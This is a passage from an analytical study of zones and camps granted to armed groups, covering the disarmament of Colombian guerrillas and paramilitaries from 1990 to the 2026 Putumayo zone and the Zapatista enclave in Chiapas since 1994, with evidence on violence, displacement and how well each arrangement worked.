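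Most of these groups had decided to stop fighting before they entered the camps, which served mainly to carry out that decision. The M-19 had declared a nationwide ceasefire. The PRT offered one in June 1990, when it asked for a camp. Quintín Lame's agreement to open its camp also provided for setting a date to disarm, and the group gave up its weapons less than three months later.

The M-19 and the EPL are less clear-cut cases. The M-19 spent almost a year at Santo Domingo before it signed, and the EPL spent nearly six months in its camps, so both had time to change their minds. Presumably they were still bargaining over what they would get for disarming. The Garnica Front's camp was officially for peace negotiations, but those took only 16 days. The front belonged to a faction that broke away from the EPL in 1990, the year most of the EPL went into the camps, and it stayed at war for four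 more years.

Disarming was dangerous. In April 1990, seven weeks after the M-19 signed a peace agreement, a gunman murdered its leader, Carlos Pizarro, who was running for president. The M-19 still did not go back to war.

The six groups together had about 3,700 fighters, roughly a fifth of the FARC's strength in 2002. The government could have kept fighting any of them without much risk of losing, and it gave up very little land.

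### Santa Fe de Ralito

The paramilitaries were far more numerous. According to Amnesty International, their umbrella organisation, the United Self-Defence Forces of Colombia (AUC), announced a ceasefire in December 2002 and in July 2003 agreed to demobilise all its fighters by the end of 2005. On 13 May 2004 the government granted AUC leaders a "placement zone" of 368 square kilometres in the municipality of Tierralta, in the northern department of Córdoba. The zone was less than a hundredth the size of the FARC's old one. President Uribe could create it without recognising the AUC as a political organisation because Congress had dropped that requirement in 2002.

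The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *Report on the Demobilization Process in Colombia* (2004) sets out the terms of the AUC's zone. The government suspended arrest warrants for AUC members inside it from 1 July 2004, initially until 1 December. This mostly formalised existing practice, since the authorities had not been enforcing the warrants during the talks. The zone was meant to advance the talks, make the ceasefire easier to verify, and lead to a timetable for demobilisation. Government forces agreed to protect the AUC members there. The Organization of American States (OAS), which had set up a mission that year to verify the ceasefire and disarmament, was to receive an inventory of the AUC's weapons.

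Human Rights Watch's *Smoke and Mirrors* (2005) counts more than 5,000 paramilitaries who disarmed in collective ceremonies by mid-2005, and Amnesty International cites reports of more than 8,000 by that September. Most had turned themselves in by early 2006. Having the commanders in one accessible place probably made disarmament easier to organise, but it did not depend on the zone. In Medellín, 874 members of one paramilitary bloc disarmed in November 2003, six months before the zone existed.

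Disarmament also did not end paramilitary control. The Inter-American Commission heard testimony about 97 forced disappearances in Medellín's poorer districts in the first seven months of 2004. Only one of the bloc's demobilised members was then under investigation for human rights violations, which suggested to the commission that the bloc's most violent men were not among those who had demobilised. Government sources told the commission that the AUC was still growing by 10 percent a year, down from 58 percent before it announced its demobilisation.

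The AUC continued to commit crimes around the zone and elsewhere. In May 2004, within two weeks of the agreement, it kidnapped Ovidio Domicó, an indigenous governor, near Tierralta. The Inter-American Commission contacted the OAS mission, and he was free within hours. Human Rights Watch says the paramilitaries repeatedly broke their ceasefire without serious consequences. A top commander who allegedly ordered the murder of a congressman in April 2005 could still demobilise and receive the benefits. These cases show that the AUC's leaders had not given up violence. They are weaker evidence that commanders directed the crimes from inside the zone, although its terms did not prevent them from giving orders to men outside.

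The Ralito zone also sheltered men who had not demobilised. According to Human Rights Watch, 55 of them had gone there by June 2005 to avoid arrest while the government drafted a law that would reduce their sentences. A bill that the Inter-American Commission reviewed in 2004 would have counted time in the zone as time served. Congress passed a law in June 2005 that, as Human Rights Watch read it, could let a commander convicted of atrocities serve little more than two years.

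Human Rights Watch considered the OAS mission a "rubber stamp". The mission's staff listed the weapons that the paramilitaries chose to hand in, but nobody recorded who had handed in each one, so prosecutors could not connect a rifle used in a massacre with the man who had carried it. The government also did not require the men to disclose their aliases, although many case files identified suspects only by alias. The mission could count guns and intervene in a single kidnapping, but it had little means of telling whether a bloc had really dissolved. The mission has remained in Colombia ever since. MAPP/OAS (2026), published by the mission itself, reports nine extensions and expansions of its mandate, which now runs until January 2027.

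Many mid-level commanders never demobilised, and they took over the drug trade. Colombia Reports, a news site, cites evidence that many leaders, including some who had demobilised, prepared for a possible regrouping and told these commanders to keep control of the trafficking operations. In *Colombia: Peace at Last?* (2012), Crisis Group still regarded armed groups with roots in the demobilised paramilitaries as a significant threat. Ralito helped reduce the number of armed men but left much of the drug trade that funded them in place.

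### Talks in Havana without a zone

By 2012 the FARC was much weaker than when Pastrana ceded El Caguán. Colombia's army had grown from about 132,000 in 2002 to 283,000 by the end of Uribe's second term. Crisis Group judged the government's military advantage irreversible, though not large enough to force a surrender. The FARC could survive in remote areas but could no longer hope to take power.

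After a year of secret contacts, Uribe's successor, Juan Manuel Santos, announced negotiations in September 2012. They opened in Oslo and continued in Havana, with Cuba and Norway as guarantors. Meeting abroad kept the FARC's negotiators safe from arrest and attack, and Colombia did not have to withdraw its army from any territory. If the talks failed, there would be no dispute over who should control five municipalities.

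The agenda was shorter than the one at El Caguán, with six subjects, and this time the security forces had representatives at the table.

The war went on during the first two years of talks. Crisis Group had urged both sides to agree a ceasefire early, but they did not. On 20 December 2014 the FARC declared a permanent unilateral ceasefire, which it suspended in May 2015 and resumed in July. Both sides began a ceasefire in August 2016. Voters narrowly rejected the peace agreement that October. The two sides signed a revised version in November, and Congress approved it.

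The FARC held back from most attacks for about two years before it received an enclave, whereas at El Caguán it had received the territory first. *The Aftermath of Peace* (Albarrán, Robles and Sanz-de-Galdeano, 2025) cites a Colombian monitoring group's finding that the FARC's offensive actions fell by 98 percent after December 2014.

### The zones of 2017

*Comunicado Conjunto # 76*, issued by the Colombian government and the FARC on 23 June 2016, provided for 23 zones and eight smaller camps where the FARC would gather to disarm. The final number of sites was 26. Each zone was all or part of a *vereda*, the smallest unit of local administration in Colombia. The country has about 33,000 *veredas*, according to El Palpitar's *Remedios, Ituango, Dabeiba y Vigía del Fuerte, aporte de Antioquia* (2016).

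The terms covered most of what Pastrana's Resolution 85 had left open:

- A one-kilometre strip surrounded each zone, and neither soldiers nor FARC fighters could enter it.
- Unarmed civil authorities kept working inside the zones, and the police could enter through the monitors.
- Fighters could leave their camps only unarmed and in civilian clothes, and civilians could not enter the camps.
- Nobody could use the zones for political demonstrations.
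- The fighters would hand over 30 percent of their weapons by day 90 after the final agreement, another 30 percent by day 120 and the rest by day 150.
- The zones would close on day 180.

According to WOLA, a Washington research group that works on Latin America, the government would suspend the arrest warrants of fighters in a zone once the FARC had listed them. Immunity was therefore tied to named people in a known place.

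Joint teams from the government, the FARC and the United Nations monitored the zones. The UN chaired every team and settled disputes, a task that in El Caguán had fallen to Pastrana, one of the two parties. The UN alone guarded the containers that held each site's surrendered weapons. The UN mission had 428 unarmed observers in the country in September 2017, according to its final report (United Nations, 2017).

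The monitors verified 473 reported incidents, but 331 were outside their mandate. Of the remaining 142, they classified 78 as misunderstandings or failures of coordination, 54 as minor violations and 10 as serious ones. Most of the violations concerned FARC members' movements, soldiers entering the security strips and irregular access checks, so both sides were at fault. The body that ran the system produced these figures, but its teams included both the army and the FARC, and either could have objected to a false account.

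About 7,000 fighters had finished handing in their weapons by late June 2017, according to the Associated Press's *UN begins removing rebel weapons from camps in Colombia* (2017). The government accredited 11,445 people as former FARC members, a figure that probably also includes militia members and freed prisoners. The UN news report *UN observers conclude FARC-EP arms removal process in Colombia* reports that 8,112 guns were removed from the camps, more than one for each fighter there.

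The FARC disclosed the locations of 1,027 arms caches. Including the weapons from these caches, the final total was 8,994 weapons, of which 6,177 were assault rifles, according to the United Nations Mission in Colombia's *The UN Mission finalizes activities of neutralization of the FARC-EP armament* (2017). The mission also collected 38 tonnes of explosives and 3,528 anti-personnel mines.

The disclosures were incomplete. The UN and the FARC cleared 750 of the caches before the mission's work ended and left the rest to the army. Colombian forces reported seizing another 351 caches, containing 599 weapons, between November 2016 and August 2017. The FARC may have concealed some of these or not reached them yet. Either way, it gave up a great deal that the army had not found in decades of war.

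The government was late in meeting its own obligations. The last containers left the camps on 15 August, more than two months after the 180-day limit, and in September only seven of the 26 camps were complete. The courts were slow to free FARC prisoners under the amnesty. The FARC finished disarming despite these delays, which it could have used as a reason to keep its guns, as Pakistan's militants did when they accused the state of breaking its word.

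The fighters' safety was a more serious concern. In the 1980s paramilitaries and forces linked to the state had murdered thousands of members of the Patriotic Union, a party created in 1985 during an earlier attempt to bring the FARC into politics. Between January and September 2017 the UN received reports that 13 former FARC members and 12 relatives had been killed. Five of the 13 had been living in the zones. Once the weapons were gone, the state posted an average of 33 police officers at each site and 350 soldiers nearby.

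Walter's theory would predict trouble disarming the FARC, because the UN's unarmed observers could not have defended anyone, but the FARC disarmed anyway. One likely reason is that it had less to lose than in 1998, since another decade of war would probably have weakened it further. The same rules might not have persuaded the stronger FARC of twenty years earlier, so the zones' design may deserve only part of the credit.

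### Two studies of the FARC's ceasefire

Albarrán and colleagues asked whether the ceasefire of December 2014 reduced forced displacement. They took 1,087 municipalities, leaving out departmental capitals, and counted a municipality as a FARC area if the group had committed at least one violent act there between 2011 and 2014. They then compared how displacement changed in FARC areas and elsewhere up to 2019. In simplified form, they estimated

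y = α + β(FARC × Post) + municipality effect + year effect + error,

where y is 1 if a municipality had severe displacement that year and 0 if it did not, FARC is 1 for FARC areas, and Post is 1 from 2015 onwards. The municipality effects remove lasting differences between places, and the year effects remove changes that affected the whole country. The coefficient β measures how much more the risk changed in FARC areas than elsewhere.

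Severe displacement became less likely in FARC areas after the ceasefire, under two definitions. The risk that a municipality's displacement rate would fall in the worst quarter of all pre-ceasefire cases dropped by 17 percentage points, from an earlier average of 74.5 percent. The risk of a rate in the worst tenth dropped by 20.9 points from 40.7 percent, or by about half. The change was small in 2015, when the FARC briefly went back to war, and much larger from 2016. There was no effect in tests that set the start of the ceasefire in 2012, 2013 or 2014.

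The result applies only to severe displacement. With lower thresholds, the trends in FARC areas and elsewhere already differed before the ceasefire, so the method would not have worked. FARC areas also began with about five times the displacement rate of other areas. Places selected because of recent violence often become calmer on their own, but trends were steady before 2015, so this is unlikely to explain the whole fall.

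Fajardo-Steinhäuser (2024), in *Peace Dividends*, tried to find a fairer comparison by setting 216 municipalities with a long FARC presence against 41 with a long presence of the ELN, which had a similar history but was not part of the agreement. He counted a group's presence as long if it had committed at least one recorded crime in the municipality in at least 60 percent of the years from 1996 to 2008, and he excluded municipalities where both groups met that threshold. The 216 include all five municipalities of the old El Caguán zone.

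From 2015 to 2019, forced displacement in the FARC municipalities fell by about 10 people per 1,000 residents a year relative to the ELN ones, roughly half the earlier average. Clashes and attacks also fell by about half, homicides by about 15 percent, and child recruitment by more than three-quarters. Kidnapping did not change measurably, but it was already rare. The comparison would exaggerate the benefit if the ELN became more violent as its old rival withdrew, but Fajardo-Steinhäuser tested for such spillovers and his findings held.

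He found no economic gain, however. Night-time light, farm productivity, new firms and formal jobs did not improve relative to the ELN municipalities. He attributes this to weak local government, which showed no sign of strengthening after the FARC stopped fighting.

Both studies measure the effect of the ceasefire, not of the 2017 zones. The fall in displacement was already large in 2016, before the fighters entered the zones in January 2017. The zones therefore did not start the decline, though they may have helped it last by removing the weapons.

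National averages also hide places where violence rose. Albarrán and colleagues cite research by Prem and others (2022), who found that after the ceasefire, armed groups outside the peace process killed more community leaders in former FARC strongholds. In Catatumbo, on the Venezuelan border, killings rose from 112 in 2015 to 231 in 2018, according to official statistics cited by Human Rights Watch. Fajardo-Steinhäuser's sample may miss some of this increase because it excludes places that the FARC and the ELN shared.

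### The fighters who did not disarm

Crisis Group predicted in 2012 that a peace deal would not win over every part of the FARC, least of all members deeply involved in the drug trade. In July 2016, before the final agreement, the First Front in the southern department of Guaviare announced that it would not demobilise. Its fighters became the core of one breakaway faction. A second emerged in August 2019, when Iván Márquez, who had led the FARC's delegation in Havana, announced that he was returning to war.

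The first faction never came under the camps' rules, and the second formed two years after the UN had removed the weapons. Neither faction is evidence that fighters used the camps to rearm, but both benefited from the FARC's departure. By September 2017 the UN was warning that armed groups were trying to lure former fighters with promises of high pay. The state had not properly established itself in the areas the FARC left, and a new group could collect the same illegal taxes there.

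The factions were still minor in the years Fajardo-Steinhäuser studied, and he considers them very small players until 2020. They then grew enough for the government to open talks in October 2023 with a group calling itself the Estado Mayor Central (Central General Staff) and to declare a ceasefire with it (Colombian government, *Decreto 888 de 2024*, 2024). In 2025, people who had fled Catatumbo told Human Rights Watch that another faction, the 33rd Front, had been expanding its control there through threats, killings and forced labour.

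## Colombia's temporary zones for armed groups since 2023

Gustavo Petro, a former member of the M-19, became Colombia's president in August 2022 and offered talks to nearly every armed group in the country at once, a policy he called "total peace". In 2023 the government began agreeing to ceasefires that left the groups where they were. Later it agreed to "temporary location zones" (*zonas de ubicación temporal*), where fighters would gather and the state would suspend their arrest warrants. The first zone opened in June 2026 with 99 fighters, seven weeks before Petro left office. His successor, Abelardo de la Espriella, ordered it closed in September.

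### The law

Congress passed Law 2272 in 2022, amending the law that Pastrana had used to create El Caguán. The main passages on zones appear in Ministerio de Defensa Nacional's *Decreto No. 0603 del 13 de junio de 2026* (2026), which set rules for the first zone. The government may agree to a zone only when a peace process is at an advanced stage. The zone cannot be in a town, and the rule of law must apply there in full. Inside it, and on the way to it, the authorities do not carry out arrest warrants against the group's members, including warrants for extradition. The law says these places "no serán zonas de despeje", meaning that the state does not withdraw its forces from them.

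Members of a group can receive legal or economic benefits only if they disarm, demobilise, cooperate with the courts and show that they intend to return to civilian life. Pastrana's resolutions set none of these conditions. The law also allows zones for criminal organisations that are discussing surrender to the courts, so a group does not need political aims to get one.

The "advanced stage" requirement is weaker than it sounds because the negotiators can declare that they have reached that stage. They did so for the first zone in May 2025, about five months before the group gave up a large stock of explosives.

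### The ceasefires of 2023–2024

On 31 December 2022 Petro announced ceasefires with five groups. The ELN had not agreed to its ceasefire, and the government soon revoked the decree regulating it, according to *La reglamentación del Cese bilateral y temporal de carácter nacional*, a commentary from the following days. The ELN later accepted a ceasefire that ran from August 2023 to August 2024. The truce with the Gaitanista army, a drug-trafficking organisation with roots in the demobilised paramilitaries, lasted less than three months. Petro ended it in March 2023 after blaming the group for attacks during a miners' strike.

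In April 2023 the Estado Mayor Central, then the largest of the FARC factions, gathered thousands of people on the Yarí plains in San Vicente del Caguán, the centre of the old zone, to announce that it would negotiate. The next month its fighters killed four Indigenous teenagers who had escaped from its ranks, and Petro suspended his ceasefire with the group in four southern departments. According to a Colombian government decree, a second truce began on 17 October 2023, and Petro extended it to 15 July 2024. On 17 March 2024 he suspended it in the south-western departments of Nariño, Cauca and Valle del Cauca, after five months.

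Petro could punish the units in one region and keep talking to the others, an option Pastrana had lacked. But the Estado Mayor Central then split. Its south-western units went back to war, and the government was left negotiating with a smaller part of the group.

These ceasefires restricted attacks on a group wherever it was, without drawing a boundary or requiring soldiers to leave any municipality. The places a group already controlled therefore became something close to enclaves while the truce lasted.

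Fighting between the army and the armed groups fell while the truces were in force. Residents gained much less, because the groups kept extorting money, recruiting children and fighting one another for territory. This pattern is what one would expect from Yamada's comparison of ceasefires around the world. The worst case was in January 2025, when the ELN attacked the 33rd Front, a FARC faction, in Catatumbo, and more than 50,000 people fled. The ELN's truce with the state had expired by then, but it had never covered fighting between armed groups.

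The groups' combined strength also grew, from roughly 15,000 when Petro took office to roughly 22,000 by the middle of 2025, according to official estimates. The ceasefires probably helped, since a group can recruit more easily when the army is not attacking it. But they cannot explain all of the growth, because armed groups had been growing since the FARC disarmed in 2017, and the Gaitanista army expanded a great deal under Petro even though its own truce was short.

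### Zones that stayed on paper

In May 2025, four months after the ELN's offensive, the government authorised a zone for the 33rd Front in the countryside around Tibú, in Catatumbo. Petro announced that the front's fighters and weapons would gather there and that the peace of Catatumbo was beginning, according to the news site Monitoreamos. In July the two sides said in a joint communiqué, *Acerca del desarrollo de la Zona de Ubicación Temporal* (2025), that the site and its surroundings needed more mine clearance first. A year later the front had apparently still not moved in.

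The Gaitanista army was far larger, with perhaps 9,000 members. At talks in Qatar in December 2025, it agreed to start gathering its fighters in three zones in the north-west in March 2026. One was to be in Tierralta, the municipality that had contained the paramilitaries' zone at Santa Fe de Ralito. None of the three opened in March. In June 2026, Colombian reporters described a much smaller site in the south as the first zone of Petro's peace process.

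That site belonged to the Coordinadora Nacional Ejército Bolivariano (CNEB), an alliance of two armed groups in the departments of Nariño and Putumayo. Both belonged to Iván Márquez's FARC faction until they separated from him in November 2024. Most of what is known about the talks comes from the government negotiators' final report, *Informe de Gestión* (2026). It reports that the CNEB has 1,800 to 2,000 armed members and close ties to coca and illegal mining. The two departments have almost 40 percent of Colombia's coca.

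The negotiators first planned to take in 120 fighters, 60 in each department. *Acuerdo Marco sobre las Zonas para la Capacitación Integral y Ubicación Temporal* (2025), the framework agreement of December 2025, provided for two ten-month pilot zones. The zone in Roberto Payán, Nariño, was still in preparation when Petro's negotiators wrote their final report in July 2026.

### The terms in Valle del Guamuez

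The other pilot zone was at Betania, a rural *vereda* in the municipality of Valle del Guamuez, Putumayo, near the border with Ecuador. Petro authorised it on 25 February 2026. The terms differed from those of El Caguán on almost every point:

- The zone was a camp with purpose-built housing, where people would train for civilian life.
- It would last ten months, until December 2026.
- Only people on a list that the government had accepted could enter and have their warrants suspended.
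- The army and police kept all their powers. They halted offensive operations against the listed fighters for six days, from 14 to 19 June, and only at agreed places and along agreed routes.
- The CNEB promised not to attack the security forces while its members were travelling.
- A joint body would monitor the zone. Its members came from the government (including the army and police), the CNEB and the OAS mission that had earlier monitored the paramilitaries.

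The monitoring was weaker than in the UN-run system of 2017. In Putumayo, a dispute that the monitoring body could not resolve went back to the two parties at the negotiating table. The monitors' monthly reports and the protocols on security and early closure of the zone were confidential, so outsiders would have little evidence to judge by if the government and the group disagreed about who had broken the terms.

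The ten months also ran past the end of Petro's term. Cuervo Castillo (2026), in *El camino de la Coordinadora Nacional, Ejército Bolivariano hacia la paz*, took this as a sign that the zone was state policy, not just one president's. But Petro had created it by presidential resolution, which a later president could replace with another.

### The fighters who entered

The day before the fighters were due, a local judge ordered work at the zone to stop in response to an Indigenous community's lawsuit. The government said it would appeal, according to El Colombiano's *Gobierno apelará decisión de juez que frena zona temporal para disidentes* (2026), and the move went ahead. The negotiators later acknowledged that consultation with Indigenous and Afro-Colombian authorities was still unfinished.

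On 18 June 2026 helicopters collected 99 members of the Comandos de Frontera, the CNEB's Putumayo wing, from five places in Putumayo and Caquetá. Oliva (2026), in *99 disidentes de Mendoza entregan armas en primera zona de paz total*, counts 86 men and 13 women. At the entrance to the zone, they handed the monitors 105 weapons, about 400 magazines and some 25,000 rounds of ammunition. The weapons went straight into the custody of Indumil, the state arms manufacturer, in Sogamoso, hundreds of kilometres away.

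Valle del Guamuez was therefore a stricter disarmament camp than earlier ones. The M-19 and the FARC had kept weapons in their camps for months, but the 99 fighters in Putumayo gave up theirs on the first day, so they could not use the zone as a base for attacks and the state did not have to trust them to disarm later.

The CNEB had also given up 14.5 tonnes of explosives and other war material in October and November 2025. Presidencia de la República de Colombia's *Decreto 1052 de 2025* (2025) suspended military operations in small areas so that experts could destroy the material. The delegation said it included nearly a thousand anti-personnel mines.

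The 99 made up only about 5 percent of the group, and the rest kept their weapons and their business. Cuervo Castillo cites intelligence reports, published by El Tiempo, warning that the CNEB might send only fighters who were already leaving. If so, the group lost very little. Nobody has shown that this happened, and even if it did, 105 weapons were taken out of the war. But a group that wanted to look cooperative while keeping its strength could well have sent about this many people.

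### Did the talks reduce violence?

Petro's negotiators credited the talks with a fall of about half in the homicide rate in Nariño and Putumayo. Their report also gives yearly figures for other kinds of violence in connection with the process:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social leaders killed | 43 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Former FARC members killed | 13 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| People killed in massacres | 46 | 28 | 16 | 7 |
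| Victims of mines and unexploded ordnance | 54 | 62 | 21 | 10 |
| Illegal recruitment | 79 | 115 | 145 | 36 |
| Forced disappearances | 270 | 159 | 161 | 72 |
| Displacement | 1,639 | 1,684 | 1,479 | 425 |

Formal talks began in June 2024, and the CNEB's predecessor promised a unilateral ceasefire that month. Some of the improvement came too early for the talks to have caused it. In 2023, when the dialogue made no progress according to the report, deaths in massacres fell from 46 to 28 and killings of former FARC members fell by more than half. The figures for mines, recruitment and displacement fit the negotiators' argument better, because they dropped sharply only after the talks had started. Recruitment peaked in 2024, then fell by three-quarters in the year the group promised not to take in minors. But killings of social leaders doubled between 2024 and 2025. The report does not mention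 this increase and instead compares 2025 with 2022.

The report also does not compare these areas with similar ones without talks, so it cannot show how much of the decline the talks caused.

Some analysts had another explanation, that the CNEB had beaten its rivals and no longer needed to kill as many people to keep control. The negotiators called this a careless dismissal that ignored the lives saved. Both accounts could be true, and the report itself contains evidence for the analysts' explanation. It says the CNEB dominated parts of the region, where it taxed people, made rules and did much of the state's work. It also says the group had encouraged people from elsewhere to settle on Nariño's Pacific coast, which increased its control over the Indigenous and Afro-Colombian communities there. Residents of such places may be safer from gunfire than before but still have no protection from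 the group that rules them.

All of this concerns the talks and the ceasefire. The table ends six months before the first fighter entered the zone.

### A second Caguán?

The government argued that it had avoided the mistakes of 1998 because it had not withdrawn the army and the fighters disarmed before they had the zone's protection for long. The negotiators also stress that they never agreed to a bilateral ceasefire. Troops could still patrol the region and destroy drug laboratories, which led to tension with residents. In September 2025, during an anti-narcotics operation in Villagarzón, people tried to burn two members of the security forces. The government's delegation left the talks until the Comandos de Frontera explained themselves, and the group then publicly condemned the attack.

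Critics called the zones a sanctuary for criminals, which seems exaggerated for Betania, where 99 unarmed people in a camp could not do what the FARC had done with five municipalities. The criticism is stronger when applied to the arrest warrants. Protection from extradition to the United States may matter more than land to commanders in the cocaine trade, and the law allowed the government to offer it before the whole group had disarmed.

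The arrest of Andrés Rojas, known as Araña, showed how limited that protection could be. Rojas led the Comandos de Frontera and represented the CNEB at the talks. In February 2025, as a round of negotiations was ending, prosecutors' agents arrested him in Bogotá because the United States wanted him. The attorney general's office held that an Interpol notice took precedence over the suspension of Colombian warrants. Petro approved Rojas's extradition that June but postponed handing him over so he could contribute to the peace process, and Rojas continued to take part from prison. Critics could see the delay as letting a trafficker escape an American court, and the arrest could show other commanders that joining the talks was dangerous.

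There was also no law on what would happen to the fighters afterwards, so the legal status for which the 99 had given up their weapons did not yet exist. The negotiators called the lack of a law the main structural obstacle to the group's disarmament and urged the next government to take a bill to Congress.

### The closure

The zone's position weakened within weeks. In early July the Consejo de Estado provisionally suspended the resolution authorising talks with Márquez's faction. The government's delegation replied that its talks with the CNEB rested on a separate resolution from 2025, according to Radio Santa Fe's *Zona de Ubicación Temporal en Putumayo no se afecta* (2026). De la Espriella, by then president-elect, was preparing to dismantle the total peace policy. Semana's *¿Qué pasará con los 99 disidentes de las Farc* (2026) described the disarmament in Putumayo as the policy's only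 tangible achievement and reported that its legal status was now uncertain.

De la Espriella took office on 7 August. On 9 September he signed a resolution to end the zone on 30 September, almost three months early. Some of the former fighters had already gone or left soon afterwards. Mejía Serrano (2026), in *No sabemos para dónde cogieron* ("We don't know where they went"), reported the risk that they would return to crime.

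The 62 who remained went to court with the support of the ombudsman's office. A judge in Puerto Asís suspended the closure and ordered the state to provide them with food, health care and security, according to Carvajal (2026), in *La ZUT para desmovilizados sigue abierta en el Putumayo*. On 30 September the government still gave them 48 hours to leave and announced a humanitarian commission to dismantle the site (El Espectador, *Gobierno dio 48 horas para cierre de Zona de Ubicación Temporal*, 2026). The ombudsman asked the courts to intervene urgently.

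On 3 October the government extended the deadline and said the former fighters could continue their legal procedures without living in the zone. El Espectador's *Decisión de ampliar el plazo de la ZUT en Putumayo* (2026) reported that the decision still appeared to disregard the judge's ruling. Pulzo's *Gobierno extiende plazo para salida de excombatientes de los Comandos de Frontera* (2026) found no clear plan for protecting the former fighters or helping them into civilian life.

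The critics' most damaging evidence about life in the camp came out in November, after the government had decided to close it. Semana's *Rumbas, peleas, licor, drogas y presencia de menores* (2026) called the camp a "mini Caguán" and reported parties, drugs, fights, abuses and the presence of minors. It put the cost at 13,000 million pesos, which is about 131 million for each person who entered. If the report is accurate, the state supervised the site badly. But it does not describe fighters being trained or hostages being held, which were the gravest charges against the original Caguán zone.

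De la Espriella's order also reversed the commitment problem of El Caguán and Waziristan. In Putumayo the fighters disarmed first, and the new president then withdrew the protection they had received in return. The CNEB's other members, well over 1,500, still had their weapons and had seen the state withdraw protection from the first people to disarm. With the policy's main sponsor out of office, the planned zones for the 33rd Front and the Gaitanista army were unlikely to open.

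## Chiapas, Mexico: the Zapatista enclave since 1994

The Zapatista Army of National Liberation (EZLN), in the southern state of Chiapas, fought the Mexican army for twelve days in January 1994. It has kept its weapons since but has not resumed the war. The government agreed not to arrest the group's leaders while talks lasted. The group's villages are an enclave only in a loose sense, because for most of the period the government set no boundary and soldiers camped close by.

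### The rising and the ceasefire

Shortly after midnight on 1 January 1994, the day Mexico entered the North American Free Trade Agreement, EZLN fighters seized San Cristóbal de las Casas and three other towns. In *Rebellion in Chiapas*, Harvey (1995) puts their number at 3,000 to 4,000. He stresses that the movement already had a mass base, whereas earlier guerrillas had hoped to win one by starting to fight.

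Most of the rebels were Maya peasants from Mexico's poorest state, where ranchers had taken communal land by force. *Waiting for Justice in Chiapas* (1994), by Physicians for Human Rights and Human Rights Watch/Americas, reports that some carried assault rifles and others old hunting guns or wooden imitations. Their leaflets declared war on the army and called on the other branches of government to "depose the dictator", President Carlos Salinas. Their spokesman was a masked man who called himself Subcomandante Marcos.

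The rebels suffered heavy casualties when they attacked an army garrison on 2 January, and by the next night they had left all four towns. The air force then strafed the hills. On 12 January Salinas declared a unilateral ceasefire, under mounting public pressure according to Physicians for Human Rights and Human Rights Watch/Americas. By a common count, about 150 people had died.

Soldiers committed the worst documented abuses, including executions and torture, according to Human Rights Watch. The International Commission of Jurists (ICJ, 1994) repeatedly asked residents about Zapatista abuses against civilians and received no complaints. Physicians for Human Rights and Human Rights Watch/Americas, however, devote a chapter to the EZLN's violations of the laws of war. The EZLN also kidnapped a former governor, Absalón Castellanos, and held him for six weeks.

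### The neutral areas of 1994

Congress passed an amnesty, the *Ley de Amnistía* (Congreso de la Unión, 1994), on 22 January. The EZLN then held talks in San Cristóbal's cathedral with the government's peace commissioner, Manuel Camacho Solís, with the local bishop, Samuel Ruiz, as mediator. The talks ended on 2 March with government replies to the rebels' demands, which *Los acontecimientos en Chiapas* (1994) reprints.

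The EZLN put the offer to a vote in its villages. By its own count, about 98 percent rejected the terms, but about 97 percent voted against resuming the war.

Meanwhile the government tolerated two neutral areas, around San Miguel and Guadalupe Tepeyac, where the Red Cross was present and the army stayed out. These were the closest Chiapas came to a demilitarised zone. The EZLN also held a much larger stretch of jungle that the army had surrounded but not entered. In August 1994 the EZLN built an amphitheatre near Guadalupe Tepeyac and hosted about 6,000 sympathisers at a convention on democracy, where its fighters paraded with white ribbons on their rifles.

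In December EZLN members slipped through the army's lines and proclaimed new rebel authorities in 38 municipalities, almost without firing a shot. Inter Press Service's *MEXICO* (1994) cited the success of the group's recent campaigns as evidence of wide rural support. The group had used the truce to expand its influence, as critics of enclaves would expect, but mainly by organising villagers.

### The army's advance and the Law for Dialogue

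On 9 February 1995 the new president, Ernesto Zedillo, announced that police had found EZLN weapons in Mexico City and the state of Veracruz and that the group was preparing more violence. He identified Marcos as Rafael Guillén, a former university lecturer, and the authorities sought to arrest him. Troops moved into the jungle and took both neutral areas. The insurgents retreated into the mountains with little fighting, and thousands of villagers fled.

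If the weapons belonged to the EZLN, it was rearming, though hundreds of kilometres from its enclave. Large crowds protested in Mexico City, and Zedillo halted the offensive within days, but the army kept the ground it had taken.

A month later Congress passed the Congreso de la Unión's *Ley para el Diálogo, la Conciliación y la Paz Digna en Chiapas* (1995), usually called the Law for Dialogue. Its main terms were:

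- Courts suspended proceedings and arrest warrants against EZLN members for 30 days, and prosecutors suspended their investigations. If talks began in that time, the suspension would last as long as they continued.
- The federal government guaranteed free passage to EZLN leaders and negotiators.
- Nobody could carry weapons at the places agreed for negotiations.
- A commission of legislators, known as COCOPA, would assist the talks.
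- A separate commission, with equal numbers from each side, would check compliance, but only after a final agreement or when the negotiators wanted it.

This law contains no clause banning army operations against the Zapatistas, though people often describe it as such a ban. Article 13 leaves the security forces all their powers, and no article sets out a zone or orders a withdrawal. The law also does not require the EZLN to disarm before or during the talks. According to Cárdenas Gracia's *Comentarios a la Ley para el Diálogo, la Conciliación y la Paz*, its essential purpose is to create a calmer atmosphere for negotiation.

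The army's restraint after February 1995 was therefore a political choice that Zedillo or a successor could legally have reversed. The protection from arrest also depended on talks, which stopped in 1996. Governments still left the warrants suspended, and in 2016 a judge ruled that the time limit for prosecuting Marcos had expired.

### The San Andrés Accords

The two sides signed the San Andrés Accords on 16 February 1996, in a highland town in Chiapas. The accords covered Indigenous rights and culture, the first of several subjects planned for the talks. They promised Indigenous peoples autonomy within the Mexican state, more control over public spending and development in their areas, and protection of natural resources there.

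The accords needed a constitutional amendment to take effect. The EZLN left the talks in September 1996, complaining that the government was not carrying out what it had signed. COCOPA then drafted an amendment, which the EZLN accepted and Zedillo rejected, arguing that it threatened national unity.

Vicente Fox, who became president in December 2000, sent COCOPA's draft to Congress. Zapatista commanders travelled unarmed to Mexico City, and one of them, Comandanta Esther, addressed the legislators in March 2001. The next month Congress passed a much weaker version, which left the states to define autonomy and omitted the legal status the draft would have given Indigenous communities. The EZLN broke off contact with the government.

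Congress granted a form of that status in 2024, 28 years after the signing, but the EZLN did not resume talks. In Chiapas, the state was mainly the side that failed to keep a written promise. Militants in Pakistan used similar complaints to justify fighting again, whereas the EZLN put the accords into practice in its own villages without permission.

### What the Zapatistas did with the area

EZLN supporters set up their own municipalities alongside the official ones, often in the same villages. In 1994 they and other peasants had also seized ranches, which they call "recovered" land. Many families now had farms they could lose if the war resumed.

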